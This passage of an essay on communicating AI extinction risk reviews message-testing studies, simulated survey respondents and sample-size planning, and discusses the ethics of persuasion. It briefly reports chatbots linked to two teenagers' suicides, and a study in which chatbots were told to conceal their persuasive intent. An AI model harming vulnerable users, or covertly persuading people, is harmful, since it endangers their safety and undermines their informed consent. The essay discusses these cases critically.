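The median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent. People also became more confident in their estimates, and 96 percent of those who answered afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The researchers calculated a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the change in the estimates, which means that the answers fit a real change far better than no change.

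But the attendees were not typical. They had chosen to spend their evening on the subject, and even before the talk their median estimate was 50 percent, far above the figure of about 15 percent that Rethink Priorities found among the American public in 2023. The Harvard researchers also asked about existential risk, not just extinction, and about advanced AI "developed unimpeded". Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70 percent and still think a catastrophe is unlikely.

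People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more (a correlation of −0.38). They may have learned more from the talk, or people who already knew the arguments may have started with higher estimates and had less room to raise them.

The researchers think the changes reflect people updating their beliefs, because those whose estimates rose more also tended to gain more confidence (a correlation of 0.29). That is reasonable, but someone who had just enjoyed a persuasive speaker might also raise both their estimate and their confidence out of politeness or excitement, then lower them again within days. A comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk, and a third round of questions a month later, would help to distinguish these explanations.

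The event is still evidence against the idea that people can't bear to think about extinction, because the attendees chose to come and hear about it, and left thinking it more likely. But the approach that worked in an evening at Harvard may be useless on a leaflet, which is too short to answer the reader's first objection.

### What a low score for extinction can mean

None of these researchers kept the danger the same and changed only the word "extinction". A message about job losses describes a different event from one about everybody dying, with different victims, a different date and different remedies. When people prefer it, nobody can tell how much of the preference is due to the words. A low score for extinction has at least three other explanations:

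- **Disbelief.** A man who thinks that AI could never kill everyone has no reason to sign a petition to prevent it, whatever the petition calls it.
- **Distance.** A woman who expects the danger in 2080 may first deal with the data centre that a company wants to build next spring.
- **Helplessness.** Someone who expects it within five years may do nothing because she can't see how her signature would stop it.

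All three seem to exist. Many of the people who rejected the CAIS statement in 2023 wrote that AI would not cause extinction or was not a threat yet. Most of the voters in Jain's poll who thought extinction was likely did not list AI among their top issues, so belief alone isn't enough to make AI a priority.

AI risk can feel distant even to people who accept the argument. In *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 post on a forum for effective altruists, someone who knows a fair amount about AI and wants a public movement admits, "I see all the graphs go up, but I don't feel it." A clearer word than "extinction" would not do much to make the risk feel closer.

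Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological explanations instead. They argue that reminders of death make people defensive, that people underestimate anything that grows exponentially, and that people engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they infer this from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that it applies to AI.

The explanation about death is the weakest, because two other themes in Trippenbach and colleagues' test also brought death to mind, yet scored better than existential risk. One was weapons of mass destruction. The other was children, and when focus groups discussed it, participants kept mentioning two teenagers whose suicides news reports had linked to chatbots. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab also takes fear seriously, and said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that both climate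 change and AI involve things "too terrifying to contemplate". But people who watched *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did contemplate something terrifying, and Trippenbach and colleagues themselves count the film as a success.

They answer that nuclear war was not remote in 1983, since everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered cities burning in the Second World War. That seems right, but it implies that familiarity matters more than the thought of death. In Engagious' dial tests, the story of a real break-in also seemed more persuasive than executives' warnings. If familiarity does matter more, warnings of extinction may do better as people see more examples of AI systems escaping control, and a score from October 2025 may already be out of date.

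Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Google data showing that searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, but stayed rare. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, and those for "AI regulation" rose with them. The researchers accept that searches are a rough guide to what people care about. People who hear that a boy died may want to look up what happened, but may not feel the need to look up a warning that AI might kill everyone.

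### Whether to lead with extinction

Campaigners have to decide what to say before anyone has settled these questions. Trippenbach and colleagues would begin with harms that people already recognise, such as threats to jobs, children and relationships. Soares would state the danger plainly. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that listeners will treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if she treats it as an obvious and serious threat. He also points out that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI laboratories share the concern, so nobody needs to present it as a fringe view.

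The message tests can't refute Soares's claim about how a person speaks, because they used written text. He supports it mostly with anecdotes, such as one about a dinner with an elected official. Appealing to the heads of laboratories also has limits, as Engagious found with conservatives.

Better evidence for his side comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that warns openly about extinction. With a team of three, it persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to support AI safety measures publicly, so the subject isn't hopeless with people outside the field. But ControlAI didn't try a message about jobs or children on other parliamentarians for comparison, so its results don't show that extinction was the best subject to lead with. Personal meetings may also have mattered more than the message, and a politician risks little by adding her name to a statement.

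#### Audience

Some of the disagreement disappears once each side specifies its audience. A parliamentarian who agrees to a meeting, or a friend at dinner, can ask how software could kill anyone and get an answer. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* advises people to be candid with friends, family and colleagues about their concerns, because people learn which views are reasonable from those they trust. A stranger who glances at a poster can't ask questions and doesn't know who wrote it. It would therefore make sense to talk about extinction at dinner and put something more familiar on the poster.

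Trippenbach and colleagues also want to choose their audience. They used surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries to identify two groups that worry about AI and often take part in politics. One is mostly educated city-dwellers who like AI but fear for their own jobs. The other is older and more affluent, and worries about society and future generations. It includes people who care about existential risks, though they tend to think of AI making decisions in war and politics. A speaker who started with that topic could probably go on to discuss catastrophe with the second group, but would probably not hold the first group's interest.

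#### Goal

80,000 Hours and Trippenbach and colleagues agree that many people already worry about AI but don't rank it highly, and that politicians will do little until the public does. The two sources disagree about what people need to care about. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over present harms will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. All of these could also help prevent a catastrophe. But they warn that the public might instead be satisfied with age limits on chatbots.

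A case from Uruguay shows how that can happen. According to Truthout, campaigners discovered that Google's planned data centre would use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day while the supply was under severe strain. The project went ahead after Google agreed to make it smaller and cool it without water. This was a success for people who wanted to protect their water, but it achieved almost nothing for anyone who had joined them out of fear of superintelligence, because an air-cooled data centre can run the same AI systems.

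A campaigner who wants an international treaty on superintelligence therefore needs at least some people to understand why it would be dangerous. She can't rely on residents who wanted cheaper electricity to keep marching once they have it. But if she wants companies to report accidents, people who care about children could be just as useful as people who understand the danger of superintelligence, and there are more of them.

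Turnout figures are a poor way to compare messages about AI risk, because joining a march takes much more time than signing a petition. About 300 people joined PauseAI's largest protest, a march in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania attracted over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The march was also not only about extinction, since Transformer reported that PauseAI's organising director used an early speech to emphasise the dangers of autonomous weapons.

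Some people doubt that a mass movement is a good idea. Leicht warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that safety advocates were "summoning spirits" they could not control. Trippenbach and colleagues cite him when they argue against a movement focused narrowly on AI safety, but they still want a public movement, and his warning could also apply to theirs. People angry about data centres may make demands that do nothing for safety, and nobody can force them to stop.

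Frightening people without giving them anything to do also has risks. After an attack by someone apparently influenced by warnings of AI doom, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the people giving such warnings should first have built a broad coalition to turn anxiety and anger into politics. PauseAI condemned the attack. It isn't possible to tell from one crime whether the warnings caused it or whether a coalition would have prevented it, but a survey that only counts petition signatures would never detect this kind of harm.

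#### Candour

A speaker can lead with present harms honestly. She may care about them for their own sake, and most people begin a difficult conversation with something familiar. But she is hiding something if she fears extinction and talks only about AI's water use, hoping her listeners will support rules they would question if they knew her reasons. If they find out, they may stop trusting her about water too. The DeepLearning.AI letter shows that critics are already looking for such hidden motives.

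People who try to speak plainly can be tempted to exaggerate. Saying "AI will kill us all" is candid only if the speaker believes it. Greenblatt would be exaggerating if he said it, even if saying it took courage.

A speaker can also do both, by describing the chatbot that harmed a teenager and then saying that she fears much worse from more powerful systems. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that adding this fear would not make people care less about the teenager. It might still make some of them less willing to sign the speaker's petition, but nobody seems to have tested that.

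## How to test a wording before using it

A speaker choosing between two accurate wordings can guess which one her audience will understand, or test both on people and compare the results. Testing takes time and money, so it is worth doing only if guesses are unreliable, which they often are, even when professionals make them.

### Predictions that failed

Rethink Priorities tested whether people could predict the results of its pilot studies on the vocabulary of effective altruism. On Manifold, a website where people bet on uncertain outcomes, it posted six questions about which of two terms or causes respondents had preferred. Bettors favoured the wrong answer on four of them. For instance, they gave "effective giving" a 72 percent chance of being more popular than "AI safety" in Britain, but it was less popular.

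Rethink Priorities asked only about differences it already knew to be statistically significant, so every question had a clear answer. But there were only six questions, and the bettors were never very confident. Even if their odds had been exactly right, there was about a one in eleven chance that the favourites would lose on four or more questions. Three of the four mistakes may also have been the same mistake, because each time bettors expected British people to prefer a general idea about doing good to work on catastrophic risks.

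A much larger study tested whether political professionals could predict which messages persuade people. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and two colleagues collected 172 messages that campaigners had used on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), they randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages about three of the issues or no messages, and then asked for their opinions. Separately, 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public predicted which messages had worked. Both groups did barely better than chance. Although 91 percent of the practitioners had helped to develop messages, neither experience nor knowledge of an issue improved their predictions.

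The task may have been unusually hard. Campaigners had already thrown out their worst ideas, so the remaining messages may have differed little in effect. The researchers also had fewer than 400 answers per message on average, so luck probably influenced which messages seemed to work best. But someone choosing between "extinction" and "human extinction" faces a similar task, since neither phrase is obviously bad.

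Experts do better in some studies. *Politicizing mask-wearing* reports that academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about face masks more accurately than laypeople, though all three groups overestimated them. In *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive*, practitioners were better at identifying the most effective interventions, and academics were better at identifying the least effective. Experts can therefore help shorten a list of candidate wordings, but their opinions are a poor basis for the final choice.

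### Polite and urgent adverts

Asking an audience which wording it prefers can mislead a speaker too. Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement, wanted more people to attend its local talks in Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. Focus group participants said they preferred polite requests. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) tested this with adverts that reached over 350,000 Facebook users.

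LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a test in which each user saw one version of an advert during the week before a talk. The text either politely invited people or urged them to act, with phrases such as "don't stand by idly". The picture showed flooding, a protest or a diverse group of people. The urgent text got more clicks than the polite one, and it did best with the picture of flooding.

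The London School of Economics (LSE) presents this as a gap between what people say they want and what they respond to. That may be right, but the focus groups and the adverts involved different people, which may explain some of the gap. Shreedhar also said that asking nicely "backfires", but the trial showed only that asking worked less well than urging, not that it put off anyone who would otherwise have come.

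Shreedhar's explanation, in an interview for LSE's *Tell, don't ask* (2026), is that politeness seems out of place in an emergency, so people stop believing the message. The researchers counted clicks, which can't confirm this or show what people understood. Shreedhar warned that some people may not connect flooding with climate change. Such a person might click on a picture of a flooded street to get advice on protecting their house.

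### Simulated respondents

A researcher can also ask a large language model to answer as if it were many different people, which is much cheaper than a survey. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues did this with GPT-4 for 70 survey experiments in the United States. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, where 1 would be a perfect match, and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

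Other results are less encouraging. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports that simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. A polling firm published the paper, and it has an interest in showing that simulated respondents don't work. But questions about how people understand phrases such as "extinction from AI" are also unfamiliar to pollsters, so simulations may do badly on them too.

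Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new survey questions before people in the Baltimore area answered them, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well (a correlation of 0.71). It failed to predict which questions would divide conservatives from liberals, and its simulated people agreed with one another more than real people did.

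That last failing matters for a test of understanding, because a simulation that makes people too alike may miss unusual readings. A language model has also probably been trained on enough text about AI risk to interpret "extinction" correctly in the CAIS statement. Bafna and colleagues distinguish choosing between questions from checking how people understand them, and studied only the first. Newer models may do better than GPT-4.1, but researchers could find out only by asking people as well.

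### A procedure in eight steps

A researcher can combine interviews and an experiment as follows:

1. Ask experts whether each version accurately states what the speaker means. They don't have to agree that the claim is true, since Soares and Greenblatt, for example, disagree about whether an AI takeover would kill everyone. But they should object if one version says "extinction" and another "disempowerment", because the test would then compare two different claims.
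2. Interview about 20 people to collect readings. Each person explains the phrase and says what it brings to mind. If one person in ten has a particular reading, 20 interviews have an 88 percent chance of turning it up. If only one in 20 has it, the chance is 64 percent.
3. Ask new people to paraphrase the phrase, and then to choose its meaning from a list that includes the readings from the interviews. The interviewees can't take part again, because they have already thought harder about the phrase than most listeners ever will.
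4. Show each person only one version, chosen at random.
5. Measure separately what people understand, what they think the speaker wants, whether they agree and whether they act.
6. Use each wording in several sentences. Otherwise, one clumsy sentence can make a good phrase look bad.
7. Preregister the test, which means recording the sample size, the main outcome and the planned analysis before collecting any answers. A researcher who measures ten things and decides afterwards which one matters will often find a difference that is only luck.
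8. Repeat the test with other audiences. The results of the Extinction Rebellion trial varied by city, and Shreedhar advises campaigners to test by location as well as by social group.

Without the third step, a researcher might find that a message fails but miss that people don't know what it means. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, a paper on medicinal cannabis, points out that messages about a "scientific consensus" work only if people know what a consensus is, and that many apparently don't. An accurate statement that AI researchers have reached a consensus about a risk could fail for the same reason.

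The choice of participants also matters. Pew Research Center warns that someone could use AI bots to answer surveys on websites that anyone can join, and calculates that five bot accounts could earn $30,000 a month. Its own panel gives each person one account and only a few surveys, so using a bot there would earn about $22. Bots would do particular harm to a test of understanding because they would probably paraphrase "extinction from AI" correctly, making the phrase seem clearer than it is.

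A researcher who wants to remove careless participants should check their attention before they see the phrase, and should not remove anyone just for misunderstanding it. Some people misread a phrase because they are in a hurry, and some of the speaker's audience will do the same.

### Seeing one version or several

Showing each person several versions (a within-subjects design) takes fewer participants than showing each person only one (a between-subjects design), but it would spoil a test of understanding. Someone who has just read "human extinction from AI" knows what "extinction from AI" means when she sees it next. She may choose the right meaning for both, even if the shorter phrase would have misled her on its own.

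Within-subjects ratings are still useful for narrowing down a long list. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* used them to pick messages about Covid-19, and several scored better than a standard public health message. When people were then shown one message each, four messages made them more willing to follow the guidelines than no message did, but none was consistently better than the standard one. A message about reciprocity beat it in one study but not in another about two weeks later. The researchers think the first result may have been a false positive, or that people's views of the pandemic had hardened in the meantime.

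### Attitudes and actions

Researchers disagree about how well a message's effect on opinions predicts its effect on behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI chatbots tried to persuade most of them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. The others discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling, with a chatbot. The persuasive conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

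The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of any strategy. Letting the chatbot combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points.

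Hackenburg and colleagues think changing minds and getting people to act are different tasks. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who had. For example, a man who already opposes nuclear weapons doesn't need more facts about them, but he may need someone to ask him to sign.

The low correlations are weaker evidence of a separation than they seem. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.5 and 0.8. The eight strategies also raised signing by fairly similar amounts, which left little variation in signing for opinions to predict. And a conversation with a chatbot may affect people differently from a changed word in a sentence.

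Older research on ordinary messages suggests otherwise. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared effects within 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. The relative persuasiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A speaker who can't measure action can therefore use attitudes as a rough guide, but if she needs signatures, she should count them, as Social Change Lab did with its petition.

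Asking people how persuasive or likeable they find a message is less direct than measuring its effect. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007) found such ratings useful early in a campaign, or when researchers can't measure the actual effect. But *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that making people like a message more doesn't necessarily change their attitudes.

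### A worked design for "extinction from AI"

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether adding "human" stops people from thinking that the CAIS statement is about jobs, and whether the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war does the same. She writes four versions of the statement. Two use "extinction from AI" and two use "human extinction from AI". In each pair, one version includes the comparison and the other ends after "global priority".

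Each participant reads one version and answers two questions about it. The researcher first asks what the sentence says could happen, and tells people not to use the word "extinction" in their answer, since repeating it would reveal nothing. She then asks which of these comes closest to what the sentence says, with the first five options in random order:

- AI could kill every human being.
- AI could kill many people, but others would survive.
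- People could survive but permanently lose control to AI.
- AI could make many jobs or whole occupations disappear.
- Intelligent machines or altered humans could take humanity's place.
- Something else, or not sure.

The main outcome is the share who choose the option about jobs. The list may prompt some people to think of jobs, but it should do so in all four groups. To check, she can have two people who don't know which version each participant saw sort the paraphrases by meaning. If hardly any paraphrases mention jobs, the list has probably exaggerated the problem.

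To plan the study, the researcher has to guess how many people in each group will choose jobs. The numbers below are assumptions, because nobody seems to have measured the real rates.

| Wording | Without the comparison | With the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "Extinction from AI" | 10% | 6% |
| "Human extinction from AI" | 5% | 3% |

### How many people the test needs

The number of people needed depends on how sure the researcher wants to be. A common choice is 80 percent *power*, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size if it exists. She also usually accepts a 5 percent risk of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number needed in each group is about:

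n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and risk of error. For 10 percent against 5 percent, the part in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.0475 = 0.1375. Dividing by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives 55, and multiplying by 7.85 gives 432 people per group. A slightly more exact formula gives 435, so the four groups would need about 1,740 people in total.

Detecting the smaller difference in the right-hand column, 6 percent against 3, would take about 750 people per group. But if the researcher mainly wants to know whether "human" helps on average, she can combine the groups with and without the comparison. With 500 people in each of the four groups, she could detect the average effect of "human" and, less easily, the average effect of the comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, three minutes from each of 2,000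 people would cost roughly £1,200 before fees.

That would not be enough to show that "human" matters less when the comparison is present. Under the assumed rates, adding "human" reduces misreading by five points without the comparison and by three with it. Detecting this two-point difference would take about 4,400 people per group, or 17,500 in all, so the researcher should probably not make it her main question.

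The misreading might also be much rarer than she assumes. If the true rates were 2 percent and 1 percent, she would need about 2,300 people per group. She can roughly estimate the rate first by asking 200 people about plain "extinction from AI". If 20 of them choose jobs, the plan is reasonable, but if only four do, the misreading may be too rare to worry about.

#### Agreement with the sentence

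A change in agreement is harder to detect than a change in misreading. In 2023, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement. If the researcher assumes that the word "human" would lower this to 54 percent, she needs about 1,540 people per group to detect the drop. The difference is again five points, but chance affects percentages near 50 more than those near zero.

Even a five-point drop may be too much to expect. If adding "human" corrects the misreading of five people in 100, that can lower agreement by at most five points, and only if all five agreed before and none do afterwards. If half of them stopped agreeing, agreement would fall by 2.5 points, and she would need about 6,100 people per group to detect that. If agreement fell by ten points, the word must have had some effect besides correcting people who thought of jobs.

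She should put the question about agreement to separate participants who haven't seen the list of meanings. A participant who thought the sentence was about jobs might see the option about killing every human being and realise their mistake. Their answer would then no longer show how they would respond to the sentence on its own.

A fall in agreement would not make "human extinction" the worse phrase, because a campaigner who looked only at agreement would choose the vaguer phrase and overestimate her support.

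### "AI safety" heard as "stop AI"

The researcher could use a similar design to find out how often people hear "AI safety" as a call to stop AI. One group would read that a woman works for an organisation that promotes AI safety. Another would read that her organisation tests AI systems for dangerous faults. Both groups would say in their own words what the organisation wants, then choose from a list that includes stopping AI development, slowing it down, testing AI systems, preventing misuse and controlling what chatbots say.

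The main outcome would be the share of people who choose "stopping AI development". If she assumes 20 percent for "AI safety" and 15 percent for the other description, she needs about 905 people per group.

She also has to decide what the organisation wants. "Stopping AI development" would be a correct answer for Stop AI, so she should describe an organisation that doesn't want to stop it. Otherwise the test would show what people expect but not whether they are wrong.

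A third group could read that the organisation "promotes AI safety, which does not mean stopping AI". The denial might correct people who would otherwise think the organisation wants to stop AI, but it might also give that idea to people who wouldn't have thought of it. The researcher should then ask all three groups whether they approve of the organisation. Some people want AI stopped, so correcting the misreading could make them like the organisation less.

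### When testing becomes manipulation

One objection to testing is that people who test messages are looking for words that persuade, whether or not they inform anyone. The DeepLearning.AI letter made a similar complaint about campaigns against AI. A campaign could follow every step above, find that "extinction from AI" gets more signatures because some people think the phrase is about jobs, and use it for that reason.

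Rethink Priorities replies that advocates shouldn't tell people whatever they like to hear or "disguise their true beliefs". It thinks testing can help them express their principles in a way that people understand and don't find needlessly off-putting. Checking that people understand a message protects them from being misled. Making the message less off-putting can be harmless, as when a speaker drops a pompous word, but it can also mean leaving out the part that people would object to.

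The objection is right that the data can serve either purpose, so a researcher should decide in advance how she will use them. She can preregister a rule to reject any wording that gains support by increasing misreadings, and publish the results for every version she tried. If people understand several wordings equally well, it seems fair to choose the one they find most convincing. A speaker who refuses to test her wording also chooses it for its effect, and she may mislead people without finding out.

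The experiment can be unfair to its participants. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone. Participants had consented to the research, and the researchers debriefed them afterwards, but by then some had given their names and email addresses to a real campaign. A test of wording doesn't need this much secrecy. The researcher can tell people she is studying how they understand statements about AI, and explain at the end what the tested statement meant. She can then ask those who signed a petition whether they still want their names on it, and send only the names of those who do.
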